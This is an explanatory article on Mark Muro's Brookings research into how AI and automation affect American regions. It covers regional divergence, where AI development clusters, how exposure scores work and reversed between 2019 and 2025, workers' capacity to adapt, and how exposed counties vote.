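# Mark Muro on AI, automation and the widening gap between American regions

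## Who is Mark Muro, and what is the argument about regions?

Mark Muro is a senior fellow at Brookings Metro, the programme on cities and regions at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Muro writes about how technology affects work and prosperity in different parts of the United States, and much of the recent work is about AI. According to the Brookings biography, Muro earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 1982 and a master's in American studies at Berkeley. Muro previously worked as a reporter at the Boston Globe, an editorial writer at the Arizona Daily Star and a senior policy analyst at the Morrison Institute, a policy centre at Arizona State University.

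Most of the reports have co-authors, so "Muro's argument" is shorthand for a position that a changing team has developed over years. The team takes much of its theory from academic economists and many of its ratings of occupations from companies, including the consultancy McKinsey and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The team's own contribution is to work out what the theory and ratings imply for particular places. *Written statement* (Muro, 2026), the text of testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 3 March, is by Muro alone, and Muro told the senators that the views in it were personal and not those of Brookings.

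Muro's argument has three parts. Technology firms and skilled workers cluster in a few metro areas (cities and the surrounding counties whose residents commute to them). Machines affect work more in some places than in others because the mix of jobs differs. And markets alone will not close the gap between regions, so Muro wants federal money to build technology centres elsewhere. Anyone can check the first claim by counting jobs. The second is largely a projection. The third is a theory of how regional economies behave, and a reader could reject it and still accept the other two.

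### How the regions drifted apart

For most of the 20th century, poorer American regions were catching up with richer ones, a process economists call convergence. *The Case for Growth Centers* (Atkinson, Muro and Whiton, 2019) cites research finding that the income gap between states narrowed by 1.8% a year between 1880 and 1980, fast enough to halve it in about forty years. Between 1940 and 1980, wages grew 1.4% faster in poorer metro areas than in richer ones. The usual explanation is that rising wages and rents in the industrial Midwest and Northeast gave manufacturers a reason to leave, and after the Second World War the interstate highways, a national telephone network, air travel and air conditioning made it practical for them to operate elsewhere.

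Poorer regions stopped catching up in the 1980s. Muro's main evidence is a chart that follows three groups of metro areas from 1969 to 2017: the top 2% (about eight places out of some 380), the median, and the bottom third. It sets each group's average wage and number of jobs in 1969 to 100 and tracks their growth from there. Hendrickson, Muro and Galston (2018) describe an earlier version, ending in 2016, in *Countering the geography of discontent*. In that version, all three groups move together until the mid-1980s, and the bottom third grows fastest in many years. Then the top group begins to grow consistently faster than the others. By the late 1990s the difference is large, and San Jose, San Francisco, New York, Boston and Washington are all in the leading group. The leaders stop pulling away in the mid-2000s, then start again. Because every group starts at 100, the chart shows how much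 each group grew but not how far apart they were in 1969.

Hendrickson and colleagues found that job growth began to rise with city size only after the financial crisis. Between 2001 and 2007, small and medium-sized metro areas added jobs fastest. After the crisis, the 53 metro areas with more than a million people, home to 56% of Americans, accounted for 72% of employment growth, while many small towns and rural counties had still not regained their 2008 level of employment a decade later.

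Researchers outside Brookings have also found a widening gap. In 1980, 12% of Americans lived in metro areas where average family income was more than 20% above or below the national figure. By 2013 more than 30% did, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How national income inequality in the United States contributes to economic disparities*. But two closer studies of who pulled away from whom describe a narrower divide than Muro does.

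In *The changing shape of spatial income disparities in the United States*, Kemeny and Storper took average wages in local labour markets from 1940 to 2019 and grouped places statistically by the path their wages followed. They found that nearly all of the divergence since 1980 came from a small number of populous city-regions that had long been rich. The other places kept converging, as some poor ones rose towards the average and some better-off ones slipped back towards it.

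Rinz and Voorheis (2023), in *Re-examining Regional Income Convergence*, used tax returns to compare each percentile of income in each state with the same percentile nationally. Across the bottom 80% of incomes, states were more alike in 2019 than in 1969. They had diverged only within the top 20%, and the top 5% alone accounted for 93% of the divergence. Comparing states can miss gaps between cities in the same state. Still, the finding fits that of the sociologist Robert Manduca, who traces the regional gap mainly to the richest people and places. If high earners are concentrated in certain cities, a national rise in top incomes will widen the gap between cities even if nobody moves.

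So this evidence supports Muro's claim that the leading regions are pulling away. Atkinson and colleagues go further than it allows when they write of "the decline of virtually everywhere else".

### Why success attracts more success

Part of what changed in the 1980s had little to do with computers. Hendrickson and colleagues point to Chinese imports, which did the most damage to small manufacturing communities in the Midwest and Southeast, and to deregulation. Until 1978, for instance, a federal board kept air fares to small cities roughly in line with those to large ones and stopped airlines from dropping unprofitable routes. But Muro puts the most emphasis on agglomeration, the gains that firms and skilled workers get from being near one another.

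Some of these gains come from size alone. A large metro area can support an airport with many international flights. Those flights attract companies whose staff travel, which leads airlines to add more. Other gains are specific to one industry. A drug company in Boston has university biologists, research hospitals, specialist investors and experienced staff within a few miles.

The process reinforces itself. Suppose a firm in a growing city makes a successful product. It needs people, so it raises wages, and workers arrive from elsewhere. Other firms then open nearby because the workers are there, and more workers come because they can find another job nearby if they lose one. House prices and local spending rise, and so does tax revenue, which lets the city improve its infrastructure or cut taxes, making it even more attractive.

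Other towns lose those workers and investors. If a large employer in one of these towns then closes, its suppliers shrink, tax revenue falls, and the town has to choose between worse services and higher taxes. Either choice deters other employers. The people who remain may be unable to leave, because their houses have lost value or their families are there. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal developed this idea for regions in 1957, as a theory of "cumulative causation". Myrdal accepted that growth in one region can also benefit its neighbours, but thought that any balance between benefit and harm was unstable, and that a shock could push a region into a long rise or decline.

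Even so, regions went on converging for another quarter of a century after 1957. Atkinson and colleagues argue that this changed because the leading industries changed. A maker of standard goods competes on price and will move to save money. A software company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the first copy of a program and almost nothing on the next, so it competes mainly on quality and will pay very high rents to be near the people who can write the better program. Workers' incentives changed too. As late as 1980, big cities offered similar pay advantages to people with and without degrees. Since then the advantage for people without degrees has collapsed, so graduates move to the big cities while others have less reason to.

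High costs in the leading cities eventually drive some work out, and under the older theory that should help places like Detroit. Atkinson and colleagues reply that much of the work goes abroad. They note that the cost of living is 34% lower in Detroit than in Boston and 35% lower in Shanghai, and conclude that firms choose Shanghai because it is itself a technology hub. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because engineers' pay can differ between two cities by far more than the cost of living does.

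Evidence is mixed on how permanent these regional leads are. Atkinson and colleagues themselves mention that Troy in New York, Cleveland and northern New Jersey were once leading technology centres, and that Boston fell behind Silicon Valley in computing and later recovered. But Kemeny and Storper find that today's richest city-regions have been at or near the top since at least 1940. Computers may have widened these places' lead but did not create it, which is a problem for explanations that begin with digital technology.

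A rival explanation is housing. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, notes that state incomes stopped converging as zoning rules tightened and housing costs rose in high-wage places. On this view, poorer workers would still move to those places if they could afford the rent. Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag, the economists best known for the argument, estimate that housing restrictions have reduced convergence between states by roughly 10% since 1980, which leaves much to be explained by other causes. Atkinson and colleagues object that easier migration would only drain more talent from the interior. I think the two sides are partly answering different questions, because the housing economists ask how a worker from Alabama can earn more, while Muro is concerned with what happens to Alabama itself.

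### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Muro's account of how machines affect work starts from a different body of economics. In the early 2000s the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that researchers study what people do at work, not only the skills or education they bring to it. Muro, Maxim and Whiton adopt this "task model" in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), treating a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over tasks, but rarely all the tasks in one job. They do best at routine work, which follows rules somebody can write down, whether in a factory or an office. They have had more trouble with abstract work, such as managing or persuading, and with manual work in unpredictable surroundings.

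Losing tasks to a machine can be good or bad for a worker. The tasks that remain often become more valuable, and cheaper products can attract so many new customers that employment rises. Employment among weavers rose in the 1800s because mechanised looms made cloth cheaper and households bought far more clothing. Whether wages also rise depends on how easily others can enter the trade. If a machine made doctors and street food vendors equally more productive, doctors would probably gain more, because new doctors take years to train.

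Exposure is the measure that Muro's team builds on this model. It is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or change. For the 2019 report McKinsey supplied a score between 0% and 100% for each of about 800 occupations, according to how much of the work existing technology could take over. To get from occupations to places, Muro and colleagues weighted the scores by local employment:

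exposure of a place = the sum, over all occupations, of (share of local jobs in the occupation × exposure of the occupation)

Suppose a town has only two occupations. Payroll clerks, whom McKinsey scored at 87%, hold 60% of the jobs, and the other 40% are in an occupation with a score of 20%. The town's exposure is 0.6 × 87 + 0.4 × 20, or about 60%. Swapping the two shares lowers it to about 47%, though the clerks' work is the same. A payroll clerk gets the same score in Ohio as in California, so every difference between places in these figures comes from the mix of jobs. The measure doesn't reflect whether firms in one city adopt new technology sooner than firms in another.

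In the Brookings podcast *How automation and AI are redefining work* (2019), Muro described such a score as a measure of stress and likely change in the workplace, and said that even a score of 100% did not mean a worker was certain to lose the job. In the 2019 report, Muro and colleagues call the scores an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", because they describe what is possible rather than what is likely. The scores also leave out new kinds of work, although occupations with new job titles accounted for half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. The report counts a job as highly exposed if machines could do more than 70% of its tasks, a threshold Muro and colleagues admit is mostly arbitrary. Their own tests suggested that a threshold between 75% and 85% would be more realistic.

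The word's meaning has also changed with the technology. The 2019 scores covered all kinds of automation, including robots. In the Senate testimony, Muro used a measure for generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images, and reported that 30% of workers could see at least half of their tasks disrupted. Disruption here includes help as well as replacement. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) is based on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It gives uses in which the model completes a task with little human input twice the weight of uses in which a person works along with it. The scores are still weighted by local jobs, but they measure something different, so a place can rank low in one report and high in another without any change in its economy.

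### Where AI is built and where it changes jobs

The two halves of the argument produce two different maps. One shows where people build AI: the researchers, start-ups, investors and computing power. Agglomeration shapes this map, and Muro and Liu (2021), in *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy*, applied the older argument about technology to AI. Muro's later work leaves more room for AI activity to spread. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy*, which Muro wrote with Shriya Methkupally in 2025, describes digital industries as starting in a few large hubs and then spreading gradually, at varied speeds.

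The other map shows where AI changes jobs, which depends on the tasks people do at work. An insurance office in a city with no AI companies is still exposed if its staff spend their time drafting letters and summarising claims. The maps overlap in places such as San Francisco, where many people build AI and many others do the kind of office work it affects, but they may not overlap elsewhere.

Agglomeration theory also describes how jobs and people move over time, while an exposure score takes today's jobs as fixed and estimates how machines could affect them where they are. The score can't show whether a firm that automates half its back office will keep the other half in the same town.

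In his testimony, Muro separates the uneven building of AI, which he would address with regional AI clusters, from job disruption, which he would address with retraining and income support for affected workers. Places with little AI can also have little disruption, but Muro told Work Shift in *Winners and losers on AI* that "a place should not think that the absence of AI is necessarily a relief." The worry is that such places will also miss the gains.

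## Is AI work concentrated in a few cities, and is it spreading?

Most of the people and companies building AI in the United States are in a few large metro areas, and this work is spreading slowly. The use of AI is spreading much faster. Muro's reports mainly measure AI development, by counting jobs, job advertisements, patents, research papers and companies. His team has made a new count every year or two since 2019 but has changed what it counts almost every time, so a lower figure in a later report doesn't necessarily mean the work has spread.

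### Five metro areas and 90% of the growth

Muro's best-known finding, from the 2019 growth centers report, is that more than 90% of the innovation sector's growth between 2005 and 2017 took place in five metro areas: San Francisco, Seattle, San Jose, Boston and San Diego. Their share of the sector's jobs rose from 17.6% to 22.8%. Atkinson and colleagues defined the sector as the industries that spend more than $20,000 per worker on research and development and have at least 45% of their workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The 13 industries that qualified account for about 3% of American jobs. They include software publishing and data processing, but also drugs, basic chemicals and aircraft.

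Axios apparently confused a share of growth with a share of jobs when it reported, in *Tech sector growth isn't reaching beyond the usual tech hubs*, that the five areas had 90% of the nation's technology jobs. The true figure is about a quarter of that.

A rough calculation from the rounded percentages shows how the two shares fit together. Suppose the sector had 100 jobs in 2005, 17.6 of them in the five areas, and added g jobs by 2017. The five areas then had 22.8% of the new total, and their gain was 90% of g:

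0.228 × (100 + g) − 17.6 = 0.9 × g

The whole sector grew by about 7.7% in twelve years. For every 100 jobs it had at the start, 17.6 were in the five areas, which gained about 7 more, or about 40%. The other 82.4 were elsewhere, where the gain was less than one job, or about 1%.

The five areas grew far faster than the rest, but their 90% share is so high partly because it is a share of net growth, in which losses in some places cancel gains in others. If employment elsewhere had fallen by 1% instead of rising by 1%, the same 40% growth in the five areas would have been about 113% of net national growth.

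The report's appendix shows that the five areas added about 232,000 innovation jobs. If that was 90% of the total, everywhere else added a net total of about 26,000. Madison, Raleigh and Denver together added nearly 35,000, but losses in Chicago, Philadelphia, Dallas and elsewhere offset much of the growth outside the five. Half of the country's 382 metro areas lost innovation jobs. Counting only those of the 100 largest metro areas that gained jobs, the five still accounted for about 65% of the gains. Some of the losses probably had little to do with digital technology, such as the 7,700 jobs lost in Wichita, which builds aircraft.

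Starting in 2005 also makes the increase larger. The share of the country's innovation jobs in the top 20 metro areas for those jobs fell about one percentage point between 2001 and 2005, after the dot-com crash, and then rose 2.2 points by 2017. Measured from 2001, the increase is smaller, from 59% to nearly 61%.

Those 20 areas are the "superstars" of the 2019 report. Atkinson and colleagues chose them by number of jobs, not by growth. Seven of them, including Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, had fewer innovation jobs in 2017 than in 2005.

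### From technology jobs to AI

Some readers suspected that the result depended on how the innovation sector was defined. The definition leaves out computer systems design, for example, whose firms might be more willing to settle away from the coasts. Muro tested this in 2020, in Brookings' *No matter which way you look at it*, by counting jobs in four digital service industries between 2010 and 2018.

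These jobs were also becoming more concentrated, but much more slowly. The top ten metro areas held 44.3% of them in 2018 and accounted for 47.9% of their growth since 2010. Because the industries grew by 4.2% a year, those figures imply that the ten areas' share rose by only about 1.4 percentage points in eight years. The combined share of San Francisco and San Jose rose more, from 7.5% to about 11%. The published figures are inconsistent, though, because Muro also gives a combined gain of just 1.8 points for five fast-rising areas that include these two.

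Many smaller places were still adding digital service jobs, and Charlotte and Boise added them at more than 7% a year. But a metro area where these jobs grow 3% a year loses share when the industry grows 4.2%, and 63 of the 100 largest areas lost share. "They're gaining jobs, but still losing ground," Muro told Axios. Whether such places are falling behind depends on whether they are judged by their own job growth or by their position relative to other areas.

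The first map of AI itself was *The geography of AI* (Muro and Liu 2021), which covered 384 metro areas using seven measures. Four concern research: federal grants to universities, federal contracts with private firms, papers at two leading AI conferences, and patents. The other three are AI companies, job advertisements asking for AI skills, and online profiles of workers who have those skills. Muro and Liu divided each measure by population and used an algorithm to group metro areas with similar results.

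Muro and Liu put San Francisco and San Jose in a group of their own, the only "superstar" in their report. The two areas had about a quarter of the AI papers, patents and companies. Muro and Liu estimated that these two and 13 "early adopters" together had about two-thirds of the country's AI activity. That figure is loose, because another 87 areas had 36% of the job advertisements, which leaves less than two-thirds for the leaders on that measure. At the other end, 261 metro areas shared 5%.

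Dividing by population puts some small cities above much larger ones in the rankings. Santa Fe and Lincoln, Nebraska, are early adopters alongside New York and Boston, while Chicago, Atlanta and Dallas are in the lower group of 87 "potential adoption centers". The rankings are therefore a poor guide to where a firm could hire a large number of AI engineers.

The pandemic gave some reason to expect AI work to spread faster, since many technology workers could suddenly do their jobs from anywhere. Muro and Liu found a modest dispersal of AI job advertisements, but thought that the sector's concentration "almost certainly persists". *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) cites a later Brookings count showing that jobs in six digital service industries also continued to concentrate in superstar areas over the decade.

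In that report, Muro and colleagues counted job advertisements for generative AI over about ten months to May 2023. Six metro areas (San Francisco, San Jose, New York, Los Angeles, Boston and Seattle) had 47% of them. The field was still narrow and ChatGPT had appeared only months earlier, so employers outside the leading centres had hardly had time to start hiring. Muro and colleagues were unsure whether cheap, widely available AI models would spread the industry out or strengthen the places that already led it.

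### The 2025 map

By July 2025, Muro's team had doubled the number of measures to 14 and cut the number of places to the 195 larger metro areas. It arranged the measures under three headings. According to Sherwood News' *Charted and mapped*, talent covers AI-capable workers and degree programmes, innovation covers research and patents, and adoption covers take-up by industry and AI start-ups. The last heading therefore mixes companies that build AI with companies that use it. Brookings sorted the metro areas into six tiers:

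| Tier | Metro areas | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | Unmatched on talent, innovation and adoption |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong on all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong on two, still developing the third |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one, with a base in the others |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three |
| Others | 43 | Behind on more than one |

San Francisco and San Jose are again the "superstars", and together they have 13% of AI job advertisements. The 30 metro areas in the top two tiers have about two-thirds.

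These numbers can't be compared with the earlier ones to show that AI is spreading quickly. The Bay Area's share was a quarter in 2021 and is 13% here, but the first figure is a share of papers, patents and companies, while the second is a share of job advertisements. The increase from 15 to 30 in the number of places needed to reach two-thirds isn't evidence of rapid spread either. The definition of "superstar" has also changed. It covered 20 metro areas in 2019 and covers two now, because the team replaced a list of the largest technology workforces with a search for places unlike any others. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* says Dallas moved from potential adoption center in 2021 to Star Hub in 2025, but the measures and tiers were new, so the labels alone can't show how much Dallas itself had changed.

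Muro's account has softened since 2020, when he told Axios, "We keep waiting for this to reverse", and doubted that it would soon. The 2025 report describes "welcome decentralization" but "only modest diffusion" beyond the main centres. Muro attributed much of the spread to universities, telling Route Fifty (*Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising*, 2025) that it often happens around places that train AI workers and do research for local industries.

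The 2021 map gives some reason to doubt that universities are enough. Its 21 research and contracting centres, many of them university towns such as Ames, Iowa, and Ithaca, New York, did well on federal grants and conference papers. For their size, though, they had fewer AI companies and job advertisements than average.

### How long does a technology take to spread?

Muro bases his view of how fast AI work is likely to spread on research by the economists Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and four co-authors, who tracked jobs connected with 29 new technologies of the past two decades, including AI. Hiring for a new technology begins in a few places and spreads as the technology matures, starting with the lower-skilled jobs. The economists estimate that full dispersal takes around 50 years and that the places that pioneered a technology keep attracting its highest-skilled jobs for decades, according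 to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*.

This supports the mixed picture of 2025 better than either extreme. It also makes the earlier findings less alarming, since a young technology is expected to be concentrated, and a map from 2021 or 2023 can't show whether AI will stay concentrated longer than others did. The 50-year figure needs some caution because it is much longer than the two decades of technologies it is based on. It must rest partly on projecting the early trend forward, and AI could spread faster or slower than that.

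The research also suggests that a better test than the ones Muro has run would track jobs designing AI systems separately from jobs installing and adapting them. If AI follows the usual course, the installation and adaptation jobs should spread well before the design jobs. Muro and colleagues report that Bloom's team had already seen this pattern in AI, but Muro's maps count all AI job advertisements the same, whether the employer wants a leading researcher or someone to set up a chatbot.

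Counts of builders from 2026 show more movement among the largest cities than away from them. New York added 30,640 technology workers in three years, partly because Wall Street firms were hiring AI specialists, according to *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years, surpassing San Francisco* (Estrada, 2026). *New York overtakes San Francisco Bay Area* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the city now has a larger technology workforce than the whole Bay Area. A shift from San Francisco to New York does little for smaller cities such as Wichita. Muro's 2019 count would have missed many of New York's new technology workers because it classified people by industry, which puts a programmer at a bank in finance.

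The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026) found the same concentration on a smaller scale in a region without a superstar city. The share of job ads that list AI skills has risen across the southeastern states since 2010, but most of these ads are in a few large metro areas, with limited spread to smaller places.

Large cities have more of every kind of job. In 2017 the 20 superstar areas had 45% of all metro-area employment. One way to allow for this is to compare AI with an occupation that every town needs. MobiusEngine's *AI jobs crowd. Care jobs spread*, a job site's count of openings on 29 October 2026, found half of the AI openings in 16 cities and half of the registered nurse openings in 277. The count splits the Bay Area into separate cities, and about a third of the AI openings named no city, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But neither problem is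 large enough to explain the gap between 16 and 277.

### Where people use AI

Most of these counts leave out workers who simply use AI in their jobs, such as an accountant in Tulsa who drafts letters with a chatbot. The best official source on how far AI use has spread is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. The share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, when Colorado and the District of Columbia had some of the highest rates, according to Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024). By the end of 2025, the share was about 10%.

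In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any part of their business, and the share that reported using it jumped from 10% to about 20%. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* explains that the new question also picks up firms that are only experimenting. So most of that jump came from the change in the question, while the earlier rise from 3.7% to 10% was real growth. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

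Business use of AI still varies by place. The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026) ranks San Jose, Austin and Boston highest for the share of businesses planning to use AI, but notes that less established metro areas are catching up in actual use. Poleg, in *Business AI use by state*, maps the survey's results to August 2026 and finds meaningful variation between states, but warns that sampling error makes precise comparisons unsafe. The survey publishes figures for only the 25 largest metro areas, so it can't show what is happening in the small ones that worry Muro most.

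Anthropic's Economic Index, which is based on records of Claude use, shows a wide regional gap that has begun to close. In September 2025, Washington, D.C., used Claude 3.82 times as much as its population would predict, while Mississippi used it about a fifth as much as predicted. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of work people do, and Anthropic found that states with more computer and mathematical workers tend to use Claude more. But coding did not dominate in the states with the highest use.

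States have since grown more alike in their AI use. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows the share of the ten highest-use states falling from 40% to 38% since the previous report. The figure appears to add up use per person in each state, so if use were equal everywhere, it would be about 20%. Use is still far from equal, but a two-point fall between reports is fast compared with a 50-year estimate for jobs. The index covers only one company's product, and rivals' customers may live elsewhere.

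State averages can also hide a gap between a city and the countryside around it. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, estimated AI use in every county from Microsoft's records. Because some samples were small and location data was unreliable, they also used data from neighbouring counties, which makes the estimates steadier but may make neighbours look more alike than they are.

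These figures weaken one of Muro's more recent claims. The follow-up to the 2025 map describes a "pronounced 'winner-take-most' divide in the nation's AI adoption" and cites as evidence that 30 metro areas have two-thirds of AI job advertisements. But firms can adopt AI without advertising for anyone with AI skills, by buying a product and giving it to existing staff. The 2025 map also shows notable adoption among the Nascent Adopters, which tend to lag in talent and research. Muro and colleagues explained the difference well in 2023, when they wrote that people everywhere could use a digital technology while the inventing, hiring and management stayed in a few places.

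## Which places are most exposed, and why did the answer reverse?

In early 2019, Muro's team mapped exposure to automation and found that factory towns and small cities in the Midwest and South were the most exposed. Six years later, its map of exposure to generative AI showed nearly the reverse, with San Jose, San Francisco and Washington among the most exposed. Between the two maps, the kinds of tasks machines could do had changed far more than the mix of jobs in these places.

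### Factory towns first

Muro and colleagues reported in January 2019 that a quarter of American jobs, about 36 million, were highly exposed to automation, meaning that machines could do more than 70% of their tasks. Exposure generally fell as pay rose. It averaged 24% in occupations that usually require a degree and 55% in the rest. McKinsey put food preparation workers at 91%, software developers at 8% and management analysts at 4%.

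Weighted by local employment, the scores for large metro areas were highest in Toledo, Ohio, at 50%, and lowest in Washington, at 39%. San Jose had 40%. Some small factory cities, such as Kokomo, Indiana, reached 55%. States varied less, from 42.4% in New York to 48.7% in Indiana.

These differences between cities are much smaller than those between occupations. Toledo and Washington were 11 points apart, while food preparation workers and management analysts were 87 points apart.

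Muro and colleagues expected well-paid workers to remain fairly safe, with one caveat: AI might start "to put pressure on some higher-wage 'non-routine' jobs".

### A partial reversal

The team returned to that caveat within the year. In *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (2019), Muro, Whiton and Maxim tried to separate AI from robots and ordinary software, using scores from Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Webb compared what inventors were patenting with what workers do. Webb collected 16,400 AI patents, used an algorithm to extract 8,000 verb-object pairs from them, such as "diagnose disease", and looked for similar pairs in the Labor Department's descriptions of each occupation. Doctors interpret tests to diagnose a patient's condition, for instance, so that task counts towards their exposure. An occupation scores higher if its matching tasks are important to the job and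 the pairs are common in patents.

The scores show how far an occupation is from the average, in standard deviations. Market research analysts were 3.03 above it and restaurant cooks 1.37 below.

San Jose now ranked first among the 100 largest metro areas, and Seattle fifth. But Bakersfield, a farming and logistics centre in California, came second, and Greenville, Grand Rapids and Detroit, all manufacturing centres, were also in the top six. Nevada showed the clearest reversal, going from one of the most exposed states to one of the least, because AI patents had little to do with hotel and restaurant work.

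The reversal was only partial because the AI of the time was as useful in factories and on farms as in offices. Much of it recognised patterns in images or predicted faults in equipment. Office and administrative support jobs scored below average, and men were more exposed than women. The next set of scores contradicted both findings.

### The office cities move to the top

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues, 2024), a report Muro co-wrote, uses scores from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of thousands of tasks. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and as half if it would need additional software.

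By this measure, 85% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. About 36% of women worked in occupations where AI could halve the time tasks take, compared with 25% of men, largely because so many women do clerical work.

OpenAI was rating its own product, and Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA helped to fund the report. The scores are also based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and don't account for its successors. Kinder and colleagues point out that scoring tasks can miss a threat to a whole job. For example, a retailer could use generated images instead of hiring fashion models, even though software can't put on make-up or wear a costume.

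In Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* (February 2025), Muro, Shriya Methkupally and Molly Kinder applied the same scores to local employment. They reported that 43% of workers in San Jose could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Toledo, which had led the 2019 list, was now among the metro areas with much lower exposure.

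The paper's note on method describes a slightly different calculation, which multiplies each occupation's average score by its number of local jobs and adds up the results. This would normally give the average share of tasks exposed, not the share of workers above a threshold. The ranking of places would probably be similar either way, but it isn't clear exactly what the 43% measures.

An example with invented scores shows how the ranking can reverse even if everyone keeps the same job. Suppose 40% of a town's jobs are in production, 40% in services and 20% in offices. In a nearby city, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%.

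| Technology | Production jobs | Service jobs | Office jobs | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 80 | 70 | 30 | 66 | 47 |
| Generative AI | 10 | 20 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The town's automation score is 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 66. Replacing the first row of occupation scores with the second cuts it to 24. The city's score falls only slightly, from 47 to 43, which leaves the city more exposed than the town.

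The example treats all office work alike, but clerical workers were highly exposed on both the 2019 automation scores and OpenAI's. The reversal was mainly between professionals, such as software developers, and people who work with their hands.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, produced a similar map in August 2026 with different data. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how far generative AI could take them over, then weighted the results by the jobs advertised in each of 386 metro areas. San Jose scored highest at 59, followed by Seattle at 57 and Washington at 54. The average was 44 and the lowest scores were about 40, so a few technology cities stand well above a large group of places with similar scores. Differences outside the extremes were also fairly small in the Brookings paper, where exposure averaged 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones.

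### Who could cope with losing a job?

A software developer and a secretary may be equally exposed, but the developer probably has more savings and more places to apply. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, another report Muro co-authored, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that difference with an index of adaptive capacity. It scores each occupation on its workers' savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to growing occupations, and the population density of the places where they work. They chose these factors using research on past layoffs. For instance, workers aged 55 to 64 who lost a job in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

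The most exposed quarter of the workforce is 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, the figures would be roughly 18.5 million and 9 million. So the workers AI could affect most are, on average, better placed than others to find new work.

The 6.1 million are mostly clerical and administrative workers, including 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries, and 86% are women. The total depends heavily on how the researchers construct the measure. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), a book chapter version of the underlying research, puts the total at 3.3 million.

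These vulnerable workers make up 2.4% to 6.9% of employment, depending on the metro area. Their share is high in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. San Jose and Seattle, by contrast, have many workers who are highly exposed but well able to adapt.

The map probably understates how much harder losing a job would be in the smaller places, because a secretary in Laramie gets the same capacity score as one in Chicago, where there are far more employers. Manning and colleagues also caution that most of the evidence behind the index comes from isolated layoffs. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks at the same time, being able to move between these jobs would be much less useful.

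The harm could also reach people who are not yet in an exposed job. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) examines how some of the more than 70 million workers without a four-year degree move into better-paid work. A cashier, for example, might become a customer service representative and later a sales representative. The report calls the middle step a "Gateway" job. Anthropic's measure of exposure combines what its model can do with records of how people use it. By that measure, 15.6 million of these workers are highly exposed, and nearly 11 million of them are in Gateway jobs. Almost half of the routes from Gateway jobs to better-paid ones are also highly exposed.

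This measure changes the ranking again. The places with the highest shares of exposed Gateway workers include Palm Bay and Cape Coral in Florida, at about 35%, and Albany, New York, at 33%, while Cincinnati and Milwaukee have 24%. Cape Coral had ranked 97th out of 100 on the patent-based list. A city with many restaurants and care homes can have low exposure overall even if the office jobs that its lower-paid workers hope to move into are highly exposed.

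Justin Heck, the report's lead author, told senators in July 2026 that AI could disrupt these routes without displacing anyone. If a company keeps all its customer service staff but stops recruiting, a cashier can't move into one of those jobs. The problem would not show up in unemployment figures, because nobody has lost a job.

### How exposed places vote

In 2016, Indiana and Kentucky, the two states at the top of Muro's later automation ranking, voted for Donald Trump, while New York and Massachusetts, the two at the bottom, voted for Hillary Clinton. This fit the familiar account that voters in declining industrial places turned against the establishment, although those states also differ in education, religion and much else.

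The places most exposed to generative AI, by contrast, mostly vote Democratic. In June 2026, Muro and colleagues reported that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties had voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, although Democrats won fewer than one in five counties nationally. Those 62 counties have three-quarters of the top 100's population and include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and San Jose. Exposure varies widely across swing states. Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states, while Nevada ranks last in the country.

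The measure gives double weight to uses of Claude that need little human input. If people in two occupations use Claude equally often, but one group hands over whole tasks and the other asks for advice, the first group counts as twice as exposed. The weighting brings the measure closer to what worries workers, but the factor of two is a judgement.

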